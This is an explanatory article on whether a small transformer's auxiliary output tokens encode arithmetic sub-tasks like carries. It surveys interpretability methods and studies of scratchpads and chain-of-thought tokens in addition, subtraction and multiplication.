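# Auxiliary tokens as intermediate computation: testing whether a transformer's extra output tokens carry sub-tasks

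## What an auxiliary token is, and two ways it can carry information

Transformers, the neural networks behind current language models, write their output one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or, in arithmetic, often a single digit. An auxiliary token is an extra symbol that a model writes before or between the tokens of its answer and that isn't part of the answer. For example, given 347 + 256, a model might write an arbitrary symbol before each digit of the sum. Removing those symbols leaves 603. The model chooses its auxiliary tokens from a fixed set called a codebook.

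In the most interesting cases, nobody tells the model what the auxiliary tokens should mean. Training may still give them a meaning, such as that a carry arrives in the next column. That would make it easier to learn how a network reaches its answers, because the tokens can be read directly, while the rest of the computation consists of long lists of numbers. *Dynamic Latent Routing* (Yu, Su and Abdullah, 2026) claims that when a small transformer was trained on six-digit addition and subtraction, a reader could see the carries in its sequence of auxiliary tokens without any tool for inspecting the network's interior. Testing such a claim requires care about what a token can hold and what the model does with it.

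### How a transformer writes an answer

The model first converts each input token into a vector, a list of numbers that it learned for that token in training. A stack of layers then updates these vectors, and the vectors computed at each position and layer are called the model's activations. Attention heads are the only components that can move information between positions, as *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) notes in its study of a small addition model. The other components process each position separately. An attention head assigns a weight to each earlier position and takes in a weighted mixture of the previous layer's activations at those positions, but it receives nothing from later positions.

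The model converts the top-layer vector at the end of the input into a score for every symbol in the vocabulary, then uses those scores to pick one symbol. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of reasoning in chess, describes this step as a collapse, because the vector may have held several candidates but the model outputs only one symbol. The model then appends that symbol to its input and starts again. *Tyler* (2026), a paper on reasoning with vectors in place of words, writes the extended input as xₜ₊₁ = [xₜ ; emb(aₜ)], where xₜ is the current input, aₜ is the chosen symbol, and emb(aₜ) is the symbol's own vector.

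Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, compare this to a person working on a problem at a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board each time. Anything the person needs later must be on the board, but it may well be in a private code, and the board need not record the reasoning behind each entry. The paper's example is a program that computes a number sequence step by step. It could add ten to every entry it writes down and subtract ten when reading it back, and it would work just as well, but an outsider who took the entries at face value would get every one wrong.

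The model writes a sum from left to right, the opposite of the order in which people add. Before it can write the 6 in 347 + 256 = 603, it has to work out that 7 + 6 produces a carry in the units column and that the tens column, where 4 + 5 = 9, passes that carry on. A cascade is a run of columns through which a single carry travels. If the 7 is changed to a 2, the cascade disappears and the first digit becomes 5, since 342 + 256 = 598.

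### Identity and activations

An auxiliary token can pass information to later positions in two ways. The first is through its identity, meaning which symbol the model emitted. Suppose the model writes K before the first answer digit when a carry arrives in the hundreds column, and P when none does. The next step can then determine from the symbol alone whether there is a carry, and so can a human reader who has worked out what the symbols mean.

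A token can also carry information in the activations at its position. Once the model has appended the token, it computes a stack of vectors there, and attention lets those vectors draw on the digits of the problem. The model can work out the hundreds carry at that position and hold the result in those vectors, whichever symbol is there, without the result showing in the printed output. The clearest case is a filler token, such as a dot, whose identity never varies. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) could often recover both numbers of a hidden addition from the activations at the dots' positions.

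Varied symbols do not settle the matter either. Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo (2026), in *Thinking Without Words*, trained language models to replace a written chain of reasoning with a short run of symbols from a reserved codebook. In one phase of training, the problem, the written reasoning, the auxiliary tokens and the answer all stand in one sequence, and a mask stops the answer from attending to the written reasoning. Anything the answer takes from the reasoning must therefore pass through the positions of the auxiliary tokens. In the first round Ramji and colleagues draw the symbols at random. The identities then hold nothing about the content of the reasoning (their number gives a hint of its length), and whatever gets through does so in the activations. The inequality that Ramji and colleagues derive for this phase makes the same point:

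I(C; Y | X, Z) ≤ I(C; H | X, Z)

Here I(C; Y | X, Z) is the information that the answer Y shares with the written reasoning C once the problem X and the token identities Z are known. It cannot exceed the information that the activations H at the tokens' positions share with C. A model trained under these conditions may later rely on the identities, but this phase does not require it to.

The second route is possible even though Levy and colleagues call the tokens the sole carrier of information from one step to the next. They are right in the sense that the activations follow entirely from the tokens and the model's weights, and software stores them only to avoid computing them twice. *Before the Choice* (2026) likewise notes that in a deterministic model the activations only rearrange information already in the complete input. But that input includes the problem, so a vector at a filler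 position can hold the finished result of a calculation on the problem's digits, which a later position can use. This is enough for a bypass, a route by which the model gets the answer without using the auxiliary token's identity.

The two routes differ in which results they can carry to later positions. A head in layer 2 reads layer 1's output at earlier positions, but no head reads the top layer's output. A result that first appears in the top layer can therefore reach later positions only through the token the model picks from it. That token re-enters at the bottom, where every layer can process it. This hardly matters for a short sum in a deep network, but the arithmetic models of Yu and colleagues have only one or two layers, so the identity route can be useful there.

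### How much one token can hold

The identity of a token can carry only a limited amount of information. A choice among M symbols distinguishes at most M cases, or log₂ M bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. A run of n tokens has Mⁿ possible sequences, so it can carry at most n·log₂ M bits, the formula that *Tools Need Not Speak in Text* (2026) gives for ordinary text. *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Chen, Leong and colleagues, 2026) gives a tighter limit, the tokens' entropy (roughly, how unpredictable they are). What N tokens reveal about the reasoning behind them cannot exceed this entropy, which in turn cannot exceed N·log₂|V| for a vocabulary V. A model that favours some symbols over others therefore transmits less than the maximum, and Ramji and colleagues found that the use of their codebook was uneven in this way, following a power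 law.

For addition the sums are short:

| What the token would have to name | Cases | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a carry arrives in a column | 2 | 1.00 |
| Whether a column sends a carry on: no, yes, or only if one arrives | 3 | 1.58 |
| The answer digit | 10 | 3.32 |
| The answer digit together with that three-way state | 22 | 4.46 |
| Any symbol from a codebook of 30 | 30 | 4.91 |

(The fourth row has 22 cases instead of 30 because a column whose digits add to 9 can only yield a 9 or a 0.)

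Yu and colleagues gave their arithmetic model a codebook of 30, so a carry would use about a fifth of what one auxiliary token can hold. The token could also encode the entire next answer digit. The model would then do all the work for that column one step early and write the result twice, first as an auxiliary token and then as a digit, which would not show how the calculation breaks into parts. Seven such tokens can hold 34 bits, more than the 21 needed for the complete sum of two six-digit numbers.

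Some of the learned tokens may simply name an answer digit. Yu and colleagues had a language model describe eight of the tokens from ten examples each, and three of the descriptions mention an answer digit of 0. A token that names a digit can also be mistaken for one that marks a cascade. When a carry arrives in a column whose digits add to 9, the answer digit is always 0, so on a test set full of cascades, a token that means "0" will appear mostly in cascades.

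Capacity can also be evidence against the reading that the tokens encode digits, because the limit applies at each position separately. The sum of two six-digit numbers has up to seven digits. If a model used a separate set of symbols for each digit position, it would have about four symbols per position, or 2 bits, which is enough to encode the three-way carry state but not to identify a digit.

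Activations can hold far more information than a token's identity. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025) puts the capacity of an ordinary text token at about 15 bits and that of one activation vector, with 2,560 numbers at 16 bits each, at about 40,960 bits. By the same count, a vector of 128 numbers, the width of the main arithmetic model in Yu and colleagues' analysis, can hold 2,048 bits. These are generous upper limits. Chen and colleagues count only the bits per number that survive noise, and they warn that the vectors may hold spurious correlations as well as useful results. Even if the usable capacity is much smaller, the activations have ample room for a single arithmetic carry.

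### Four claims of increasing strength

"The tokens encode the carries" can mean at least four things. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of neuroscience to separate four questions that interpretability researchers tend to conflate: whether information is present in a component, whether later computation uses it, what role the component plays, and how the roles fit together. Claims about auxiliary tokens need much the same distinctions. Below, a sub-task is one named part of the computation, such as producing a carry in one column.

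The weakest claim is that an observer can predict the sub-task from the token. In the example, K appears before the first digit of 603 and of thousands of other sums in which a carry reaches that column, and P appears where no carry does. The evidence is a count of how often each token appears with each sub-task, on problems that were not in the training data. Predictions from the token must be more accurate than guesses based on how common each sub-task is, and more accurate than guesses based only on the answer digit and its position. Even perfect accuracy would not show whether the model uses K in later steps. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, makes the same point about probes, which are classifiers trained to predict some property from a model's activations. A probe's high accuracy shows that the activations contain the information, but later steps may not use it.

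Darade and Thorat (2026) found an example of this in *Represented Is Not Computed*. Their transformers receive a number N, a base B and a digit position D, and must give that digit of N written in base B. The textbook method divides N by Bᴰ, and simple probes recovered this quotient almost perfectly (R² of 0.96, where 1 is perfect) from the activations at the position of D. Probes could also recover much of it from the same networks before any training, which is a reason not to rely on probes alone. Darade and Thorat then replaced what the answer positions read from that position with the corresponding activations from another problem. When the other problem differed only in N or only in B, the answer never changed. When it differed in D, the model gave the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. So the answer positions used only D from that position, even though the quotient was also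 available there. An auxiliary token can hold much less information than an activation vector, including information the model doesn't use, but the model picks the token from such a vector, so the token can inherit a correlation with the carries in the same way.

A stronger claim is that the model reads the token. To test this, the experimenter changes the symbol, leaves the rest of the input alone, and lets the model continue. Any change in what follows comes from the token's identity, since nothing else in the input differs. If P replaces K in 347 + 256, a model that reads P as "no carry arrives" should write 5 instead of 6. But a model that reads P as "the next digit is 5" should do the same, if P came from 342 + 256. A third problem, 647 + 256 = 903, distinguishes the two readings. With P in front of the first digit of the sum, the model should write 8 if it reads P as "no carry arrives"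 and 5 if it reads P as "the next digit is 5". This is why the experimenter has to write down the prediction beforehand. Hu and colleagues note more generally that an intervention that changes the output shows that a component matters, but several accounts of what the component does may fit the same change.

A poor tally does not rule out that the model uses the token, either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision transformers that count objects. Replacing certain activations changed the model's count, even though probes recovered little about the count from them.

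The next claim is that the model cannot do without the token. A model may read K but still be able to compute the carry without it, because the digits 7 and 6 remain in the input, where attention can reach them. A knockout tests this by replacing the auxiliary tokens with a neutral symbol. If the model still writes 603, it did not need K. If it now fails on sums with a carry but gets 123 + 456 right, it needed K for the carry. If it fails on every sum, the result is harder to interpret, because the tokens may have held whole digits or the neutral symbol may have disrupted the model.

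Hu and colleagues note that suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts singing at once, while birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden intervention also upset circuits downstream, so its effect can overstate the region's role. In a network, a knockout can also understate a component's role, because later components sometimes make up for part of what a disabled attention head did. A knockout therefore needs a replacement symbol that the model saw in training, and ideally a comparison with a second model that had only filler tokens from the start. Training the second model separately tests whether the architecture could have solved the task without any message in the tokens.

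The strongest claim is that the token corresponds to one mechanism inside the model. For K, this would mean that a particular set of attention heads detects the carry from the units column and makes the model output K, and that some head at the next step reads K and changes a 5 to a 6. Disabling the detecting heads should then remove K from sums like 347 + 256 without changing the other tokens. Only this claim requires tracing the circuit (the heads and other components that together carry out the sub-task) and disabling its parts one by one.

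Addition models give mixed evidence on whether circuits here will divide neatly by sub-task. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) examined models without auxiliary tokens. After the equals sign, all the components in use at a given position serve a single answer digit, but before it, one component often serves several. In a model that handled both addition and subtraction, some heads at the last positions served three classes of question. A token could therefore match one sub-task perfectly even if the head that produces it has several functions. A circuit that suffices may also not be the only one that does. Darade and Thorat kept about a fifth of the candidate attention links in their model, which still got 93.40% of answers right, but they say their search does not prove the circuit unique.

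## Choosing a task whose parts are known

Testing even the weakest claim about auxiliary tokens, that an observer can predict the sub-task from the token, requires a list of sub-tasks and a rule for deciding which one applies at each step. Few tasks come with such a list. Yu and colleagues also tried their method on ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, and found that runs of the learned symbols tended to occur with particular topics, such as physics or biology. But a topic is not a step in a computation, and nobody knows which steps a language model should take to answer a question about genotypes. If a symbol occurred with no particular topic, we couldn't tell whether it had no function or a function unrelated to topics.

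Arithmetic avoids this problem. A short program can work out what happens in every column of a sum without looking at the model. Six-digit numbers (counting leading zeros) form a trillion pairs, too many for a small network to memorise. Experimenters can also choose how many carries each problem has.

Addition also gives the model a reason to pass on an intermediate result, because the model writes the highest digit first while carries travel up from the lowest. The one-layer model in *Understanding Addition in Transformers* can't handle long cascades of carries reliably. For a typical digit, its three attention heads look at that digit's own column and the two columns to its right. It gets 45 + 55 = 100 right but has trouble with 445 + 555 = 1000. A later paper by Quirke, Neo and Barez, *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers*, reports that such a model answers 555 + 446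 with 0901 instead of 1001. The carry from the units turns the tens digit into a 0, but the model doesn't carry the resulting 1 into the hundreds. We can therefore predict from the structure of the task which sums this model gets wrong, and an auxiliary token that supplied the missing carry should fix them.

### The ten column labels

The 2023 paper named five parts of an addition: Base Add, Make Carry 1, Make Sum 9, Use Carry 1 and Use Sum 9. Yu and colleagues use a scheme derived from this one, with five labels for addition columns and five for subtraction columns. The last column of the table is calculated from the definitions.

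| Label | Condition in the column | Digit the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| SA | The digits add to 8 or less, with no carry in or out | Their sum |
| SC | The digits add to 10 or more, which generates a carry | Their sum minus 10, plus 1 if a carry arrives |
| SS | The digits add to 9, so the carry is uncertain | 9, or 0 if a carry arrives |
| UC | A carry arrives from the right and changes the digit | One more than without the carry (9 becomes 0) |
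| US | A carry passes through a run of columns that each add to 9 | Always 0 |
| MD | The upper digit is at least as large as the lower, with no borrow | Their difference |
| MB | The upper digit is smaller, which generates a borrow | Their difference plus 10, minus 1 if a borrow arrives |
| ME | The digits are equal, so the borrow is uncertain | 0, or 9 if a borrow arrives |
| UB | A borrow arrives from the right | One less than without the borrow (0 becomes 9) |
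| UD | A borrow passes through a run of columns with equal digits | Always 9 |

The conditions for these types overlap as worded, although Yu and colleagues call the types mutually exclusive. A column with 7 + 5 and an arriving carry is both SC and UC, and two equal digits satisfy both MD and ME. Any count of how often a token occurs with a label therefore depends on which label takes precedence, which the definitions don't specify.

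The names can also be misleading, because Quirke and colleagues use some of them for operations. Their SAₙ is the last digit of the sum in column n, ignoring carries, and a model has to compute it in every column, including those that Yu and colleagues label SC or US. Yu and colleagues' labels describe the situation in a column, which may take several operations to handle, so a token that tracks a label perfectly may still not correspond to any single operation.

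### The three-way carry state

A model that works from the left can't yet tell whether a column whose digits add to 9 will send a carry on. Quirke and colleagues therefore give each column n, with digits Dₙ and D′ₙ, one of three states (they number columns from the right, starting with 0 for the units):

STₙ = 0 if Dₙ + D′ₙ ≤ 8 (no carry)

STₙ = 1 if Dₙ + D′ₙ ≥ 10 (a carry)

STₙ = U if Dₙ + D′ₙ = 9 (uncertain)

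The units column is an exception. Nothing can arrive from its right, so a 9 there counts as 0. A function called TriAdd combines two states by keeping the left one unless it is uncertain:

TriAdd(X, Y) = Y if X = U, and X otherwise

Repeated use of TriAdd gives SVₙ, the carry that column n really sends on once the model has taken the columns to its right into account. For the hundreds column this is SV₂ = TriAdd(TriAdd(ST₂, ST₁), ST₀). Since ST₀ is never uncertain, SVₙ always comes out as 0 or 1. Each answer digit is then

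Aₙ = (SAₙ + SVₙ₋₁) mod 10

and the leading digit is simply the carry out of the highest column.

Yu and colleagues use the example 959,271 + 040,756 = 1,000,027, which is hard for the algorithm because the carry from the tens column passes through every column to its left. When several labels fit a column, the table lists the most specific one first.

| Column | Digits | Carry in | State | Answer digit | Labels that fit |
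|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millions | none | 1 | none | 1 | UC |
| Hundred thousands | 9 + 0 | 1 | U | 0 | US, UC, SS |
| Ten thousands | 5 + 4 | 1 | U | 0 | US, UC, SS |
| Thousands | 9 + 0 | 1 | U | 0 | US, UC, SS |
| Hundreds | 2 + 7 | 1 | U | 0 | US, UC, SS |
| Tens | 7 + 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | SC |
| Units | 1 + 6 | 0 | 0 | 7 | SA |

The model reads 040,756 one digit at a time, so it can classify the columns from left to right. The first four columns are all U, and TriAdd(U, U) is U, so the combined result is still U after four digits. The fifth digit completes the tens column, 7 + 5 = 12, whose state is 1. That settles every uncertain column above it, and the final digit can't change the result because TriAdd keeps a value that is already settled. The model can now write the leading 1. For the next digit, it adds the carry SV₄ = 1 to SA₅ = 9 and writes 0. It computes the following three digits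 the same way. In the tens column, SA₁ is 2 and there is no carry, so the model writes 2. It then writes the final digit, 7. Quirke and colleagues ran the procedure as an ordinary program on a million additions without errors.

Subtraction works the same way with borrows. A column is certain to borrow if its upper digit is smaller, certain not to if it is larger, and uncertain if the two are equal. In 447 − 149 = 298, the units column borrows, the two 4s in the tens column pass the borrow on, and the tens digit becomes 9. Negative answers add a complication that none of the ten labels covers. For 325 − 329 = −004, the model has to subtract the upper digits from the lower ones, so it must determine the sign of the whole answer before writing any digit.

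### When a cascade token could be a digit token

Yu and colleagues report that on this sum, tokens t2 and t6 cluster on the columns the carry passes through, while t16 marks the column where it starts and t3 marks the units. They give this as an example of carries that a reader can see in the tokens. But a column that adds to 9 always gives 0 when it receives a carry. The four zeros in 1,000,027 are in exactly the four columns that add to 9, so a token that meant "the next digit is 0" would fall on the same columns. Likewise, a token that seemed to mark a cascade of borrows could mean "the next digit is 9", because a column with two equal digits always gives 9 when it receives a borrow.

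A second sum with the same answer could distinguish the two readings. In 600,012 + 400,015 = 1,000,027, no column adds to 9. Three of the zeros come from 0 + 0 and one from 6 + 4, and the only carry becomes the leading digit. If the model emits the same tokens for both sums, they probably describe the answer, but if the tokens on the zeros change, they hold information about how those zeros arose.

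The labels also differ from the three-way state. Yu and colleagues match the uncertain state U to a token called t21, which appears at the fourth answer digit, the thousands. They found that the digits added to 9 in 95% of its uses and that a carry was passing through in 93%. So t21 almost never appears when a column adds to 9 but no carry arrives, even though such a column is just as uncertain until the model has looked further right. Unless the test problems contain few such columns, t21 looks more like a sign that the carry has arrived, or that the next digit is 0, than a sign of uncertainty.

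### What a test set full of cascades does to the counts

Long cascades are rare in random sums. Of the 100 possible digit pairs, 45 add to 10 or more and 10 add to exactly 9. The chance that the tens column starts a carry and all four columns above it add to 9, as in the worked sum, is therefore 0.45 × 0.1⁴, or about one in 22,000. A model could fail on every such sum without visibly changing its average. Quirke and colleagues trained a one-layer model on five-digit addition to reproduce the earlier result, and it got 1.26% of a million questions wrong. By the same arithmetic, a carry passes through two or more columns in 1.35% of random five-digit sums, so those cascades could account for nearly all of its errors.

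For this reason Yu and colleagues built their test set of 2,600 problems from 26 groups of 100, several of which consist only of cascades. This makes failures visible, but it also means that accuracy on this set can't be compared with accuracy on random sums. (Their names for the groups need some care. They call the worked sum four-deep, after its four columns that add to 9. By that count a six-digit sum can't be more than five-deep, so their "6-deep" group must count something else as well, such as the column where the carry starts.)

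The enriched test set also makes the confusion between cascades and zeros worse. In a random addition, about 5% of thousands columns add to 9 and receive a carry, which gives a 0. Another 5% or so give a 0 because the digits add to 10 or to 0 and no carry arrives. On random sums, a token that simply meant "0" would therefore fall on cascade columns about half the time. If half of the thousands columns in the test are US and the rest are as in random sums, the same token would fall on US columns 95% of the time, with no change to the model.

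The real test set may be close to this. The counts for t21 imply about 670 problems with a US column in the thousands, while 2,600 random additions would contain at most 130. If about half the problems are additions, then about half of their thousands columns are US, and a token for the digit 0 in additions would score roughly the same 93% as t21. The score alone therefore can't show whether t21 marks a US column or the digit 0. It would help to check whether, among columns whose answer digit is 0, the token still distinguishes 9 plus a carry from 10 without one.

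### Choosing a model that needs the tokens

A model that can already add without auxiliary tokens gains little from using them, even if it learns to emit some that correlate with carries. Of the 46 models that Quirke and colleagues trained, all without auxiliary tokens, 29 made fewer than ten errors on a million questions. These models have two to four layers. Longer numbers don't make the task much harder. A model with two layers and three attention heads per layer made only one error per million on 13-digit additions. Subtraction is less reliable, and five of the seven models trained on it alone made ten or more errors per million questions.

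The remaining option is to make the model smaller. The smallest model with which Quirke and colleagues substantially reduced the error on addition had two layers with three heads each. Two layers with two heads each didn't work, and neither did one layer with four or five. Yu and colleagues tested three smaller shapes: one layer with two heads, one layer with three, and two layers with one head each. The last of these, their main model, got 73% of the test right when trained on 100,000 problems without auxiliary tokens, and 95% when trained with them. This leaves room for the tokens to improve accuracy, and the model gets enough answers right for an experimenter to see if an intervention lowers it.

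Size may not be the only reason the plain model falls short. Quirke and colleagues generated new problems at every training step, one to four million in total, and altered 60% of them to include more of the rare cases, such as columns that add to 9. Yu and colleagues went through a fixed set 20 times. The plain version of their main model got 16% right when that set held 10,000 problems and 59% when it held 50,000, so part of the shortfall with the smaller sets came from a lack of examples. The score was 75% with 75,000 problems and 73% with 100,000, which suggests that more data of the same kind had stopped helping. It is not known whether millions of problems rich in cascades would have closed the gap. If they would have, the extra tokens make up for missing examples as much as for missing layers.

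### Does a trained model divide the task this way?

The labels are only useful if the network's own computation has similar parts, and there is some reason to doubt that it does. In *Shattered Compositionality*, Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits each and tracked each answer digit's error rate during training. The models learned the thousands digit first and the units digit last, even when the output was reversed so that they had to write the units first, as a person would. Larger models, a pretrained model with a billion parameters, and training on sums broken up by place value didn't produce the human order either.

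Zhao and colleagues think that models learn the easiest correlations first. The leading digit of the answer is correlated with the leading digit of each input, but a lower answer digit is correlated with individual input digits only once the carry out of its column is known. When they replaced the thousands digit in the training data with a random one, the models mostly stayed near chance on the lower digits, even after hundreds of thousands of steps.

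Qiu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies*, found nearly the opposite. Their one-layer model, which adds two five-digit numbers, learned the units digit fastest and mastered columns without a carry before columns with one, and they conclude that it learns much as people do. The difference between the tasks may explain the disagreement. The units digit of the sum depends on one of 100 digit pairs when there are two numbers, but on one of 10,000 combinations when there are four, and knowing three of those four digits doesn't help predict it. The order in which a model learns the digits also doesn't determine the procedure it finally uses. Zhao and colleagues note that their measurements treat the model as a black box and don't identify its circuits.

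Evidence from inside large language models is harder to dismiss. Zhao and colleagues cite work that found a "bag of heuristics", or several partial methods side by side, in these models. They also cite work in which one mechanism estimates the size of a sum while another finds its last digit. Quirke and colleagues mention similar findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial language model, and don't claim that their own results transfer to such systems. A model that adds this way might learn an auxiliary token for "the total is just over a million", which none of the ten labels would capture.

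The case for the labels is stronger in small models trained only on arithmetic. All 27 accurate addition and mixed models that Quirke and colleagues examined contain the same sub-tasks, although different heads perform them. Causal tests on four models support the account of how carries travel. Quirke and colleagues also arrived at the three-way state by studying trained networks, rather than by expecting the networks to copy a human method.

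Even these networks don't follow the algorithm exactly. Some compute a yes-or-no carry that the three-way state makes redundant. The algorithm has the final carry ready by the equals sign, but in the models it appears only when they output the digit. One mixed model predicts the sign of a subtraction from the first digit of the question, since a number that starts with 8 or 9 is probably the larger one. This prediction is sometimes wrong, which hurts accuracy.

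Yu and colleagues' models are smaller still and trained with auxiliary tokens, so none of these checks covers them directly, and it is only a hypothesis that the ten labels describe how they divide the task. A close match between tokens and labels would support this hypothesis, provided the answer digit doesn't explain the match equally well. A poor match would be harder to interpret, because the tokens might be meaningless or might follow some other division of the task, such as the digit sum or the rough size of the total. Scoring the tokens against those alternatives too would take almost no extra work, since a program can compute them from the problem as easily as it computes the labels.

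## Tokens whose meaning is taught: written-out carries and partial results

Written-out arithmetic provides a positive control, a case where we already know what the tests should find. When the training data spell out every carry, each auxiliary token has an intended meaning. If a test fails on these tokens, we can't learn much from it about tokens whose meaning nobody chose, because a poor match between tokens and labels could result from the test missing a meaning that is there.

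### Scratchpads and output formats

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained language models to write out the steps of a calculation in a "scratchpad" before giving the answer. For 29 + 57, the model first copies the problem and writes "C: 0", because there is no carry yet. It then adds 9 and 7 and writes the digit 6 with "C: 1". Next it adds 2, 5 and the carry, puts an 8 in front of the 6 and writes "C: 0". Finally it gives the answer, 86. The marker token "C:" is the same in every problem, so it holds no information about any particular sum, but it shows that the next symbol is the carry.

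The models were first trained on web text and dialogue, then on 100,000 sums of numbers with up to eight digits. Above a certain size, models with a scratchpad could solve such sums, while models without one failed even at a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), the largest size tested. On sums of nine- and ten-digit numbers, longer than any in training, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while models with one improved with size. Scratchpads also raised a model's accuracy at evaluating polynomials from 31.8% to 50.7%. But after training on only 374 programming problems, a model that used a scratchpad to trace each program line by line predicted the output correctly for 5% of test problems, compared with 10% for a model that answered directly.

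*Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared four ways of writing sums of numbers with up to three digits, using a six-layer transformer with 10.6 million parameters, trained from scratch. The table shows 347 + 256 = 603 in each format. A stands for a digit of the answer and C for a carry.

| Format | The sum as written | Training examples needed for full accuracy |
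|---|---|---|
| Plain | 347+256=603 | Not reached; just over 85% with 10,000 |
| Reverse | 347+256=306, with a dollar sign at each end | About 2,500 in one passage of the paper, over 4,000 in another |
| Simplified scratchpad | A->3, C->1; A->0, C->1; A->6, C->0; 603 | 2,000 |
| Detailed scratchpad | [3,4,7] has 3 digits. [2,5,6] has 3 digits. [3,4,7] + [2,5,6], A=[], C=0, 7+6+0=13, A->3, C->1. [3,4] + [2,5], A=[3], C=1, 4+5+1=10, A->0, C->1. [3] + [2], A=[0,3], C=1, 3+2+1=6, A->6, C->0. [] + [], A=[6,0,3], C=0, END. 603 | 1,000 |

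The reverse format reaches full accuracy without written carries. Much of the scratchpads' advantage over the plain format may therefore come from their order, since they also start with the units digit. The written carries further reduce the number of examples needed, but not necessarily the amount of text, because one detailed scratchpad example is about twenty times as long as a plain one.

A model that writes in reverse can also infer a carry from the digit it has just written. If 7 + 6 has produced a 3, which is smaller than 7, there must have been a carry. Lee and colleagues replaced the first two digits of reversed answers with random wrong ones and let the model write the third. The third digit was exactly right 81.26% of the time and never off by more than one. The model evidently adds the column from the problem itself but takes at least some of its carries from the digits already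 written, so an ordinary answer digit can provide the same information as a carry token.

The choice of steps also matters. Lee and colleagues tried two scratchpads for subtraction. The first works through the columns and handles the sign at the end, so for 128 − 367 the model writes 1, 6 and −3, then combines them as −300 + 61 = −239. The second starts by comparing the two numbers and swaps them if the second is larger. It did considerably worse, mostly because the model got the comparison wrong, even though it carried out the other steps correctly. A written step helps only if the model can produce it reliably, and this one requires comparing two whole numbers at once.

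### Keeping only the values, then changing them

Higher accuracy doesn't show that the answer depends on the written values. Zhu, Wang and Sui (2025) tested for this dependence directly in *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables*. They trained Qwen-2.5-1.5B, a small general-purpose language model, to write out its reasoning before the answer (a chain of thought) on two tasks.

The first task is long multiplication. For 3773 × 6821, the model multiplies 3773 by 1, 20, 800 and 6000, one digit at a time, and then adds the four partial products. A typical line reads "3*8=24, digit 4, carry 2". In the second task, the model has to find the path with the largest sum through a grid of two-digit numbers, from the top left to the bottom right, moving only right or down. Its chain of thought is a second grid containing the best total for every cell:

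best total at a cell = the larger of the totals above and to the left + the number in the cell

Each entry is easy to compute once the model has written the earlier ones. Zhu and colleagues generated 100,000 problems of each size and used 90% of them for training. The model was nearly perfect at multiplication with a chain of thought, but without one it began to struggle when both numbers had three digits and failed completely on larger numbers. The larger grids showed the same contrast.

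They then removed the words from the multiplication examples (the grids contain none), so that the line above became "3*8 4 2", and trained a new model on these examples. This also removed the product, 24, and left only its digit and carry. Accuracy stayed about the same or rose slightly, so the markers "digit" and "carry" are unnecessary when the order of the numbers shows what they are. But because this was a new model, the result doesn't show that the first one didn't use its markers.

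The values don't have to be ordinary digits either. Zhu and colleagues combined each digit and carry into a single vector of 20 numbers, ten for each, and multiplication accuracy hardly changed. Using vectors for the grid totals lowered accuracy by 9% on four-by-five grids. When they merged neighbouring grid cells, so that one token could require three rounds of comparing and adding, accuracy on larger totals fell almost to zero. Tokens seem to be useful only if the model can compute each one from the last in a single pass.

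To test whether the answer depended on the values, they replaced one number in the trained model's written chain of thought with a random number of the same length, deleted everything after it, and let the model continue. They counted the change as successful if the final answer matched a simulation that used the altered number. In 8493 × 7, for example, the units give 21, so the model carries a 2. If that 2 becomes a 4, the tens column gives 63 + 4 = 67 instead of 65, and the product should change from 59,451 to 59,471, which is what the model wrote.

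On multiplication, 7,383 of 9,999 changes (74%) succeeded, a lower rate than on the grids. The 2,616 failures included 1,291 shortcuts, 767 mistakes in adding the partial products and 496 partial products that didn't match the digits above them. One shortcut appeared when the experimenters changed a carry in 7967 × 1000 from 0 to 9. The next written digit changed as predicted, but the model still gave 7,967,000 as the partial product, apparently because it copies a number when multiplying it by 1. So a token can affect one later step but not another.

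The 74% is one overall figure for all the numbers Zhu and colleagues changed, so it doesn't measure how often the model uses a carry. Those numbers included digits, carries, partial products and the final result at the end of the chain, which the model only has to copy into its answer. A failure also doesn't always mean the model ignored the altered number, since it may have used that number and then made a mistake in the addition. Still, a model that ignored its written values would have kept giving the original answer, and in most cases this one gave the predicted new answer.

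### How a small transformer uses the last result

Cabannes, Arnal and colleagues (2024), in *Iteration Head*, worked out how a transformer with two layers and one attention head per layer can do this. The model receives a sequence of inputs x₁ to x_L, followed by an end marker, and writes a series of results:

sₜ = F(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Each result depends on the previous result and one new input. In the parity task, for instance, the result is 1 if the number of 1s so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the input 1011, the model should write 1, 1, 0, 1.

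When the model is about to write sₜ, the previous result is the last token in the sequence. It is already at the position where the model is computing, and the residual connection, which adds each layer's input to its output, passes it upwards. Attention only has to fetch the right input. The first head finds the end marker, which is at position L + 1, while the last written token is at position L + t. The first feed-forward layer, which processes each position separately, can then compute

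(L + t) − (L + 1) + 1 = t

and the second head fetches the input at position t. The second feed-forward layer combines it with the previous result. In the example, when the model is about to write the third result, its last token is at position 7 and the marker is at position 5. Since 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, the second head fetches the third input, a 1. The previous result is also 1, so the model writes 0.

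The trained models showed this attention pattern, and accuracy stayed perfect when Cabannes and colleagues removed all other attention links. When they blocked either head's link, accuracy fell nearly to chance. They also retrained only the second feed-forward layer of a model that had learned to copy its input, this time on parity. The model reached 100% accuracy in fewer than 20 passes through the data, which suggests that this layer computes F and that the heads can serve more than one task.

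However, other circuits can produce the same written results. In models with short vectors, the second head sometimes attended only to every other position, possibly because the first layer had already combined neighbouring inputs. A single-layer model, which can't contain the two-layer circuit, also learned to write correct parity results. We therefore can't tell how a model uses its intermediate results just from the fact that they are correct.

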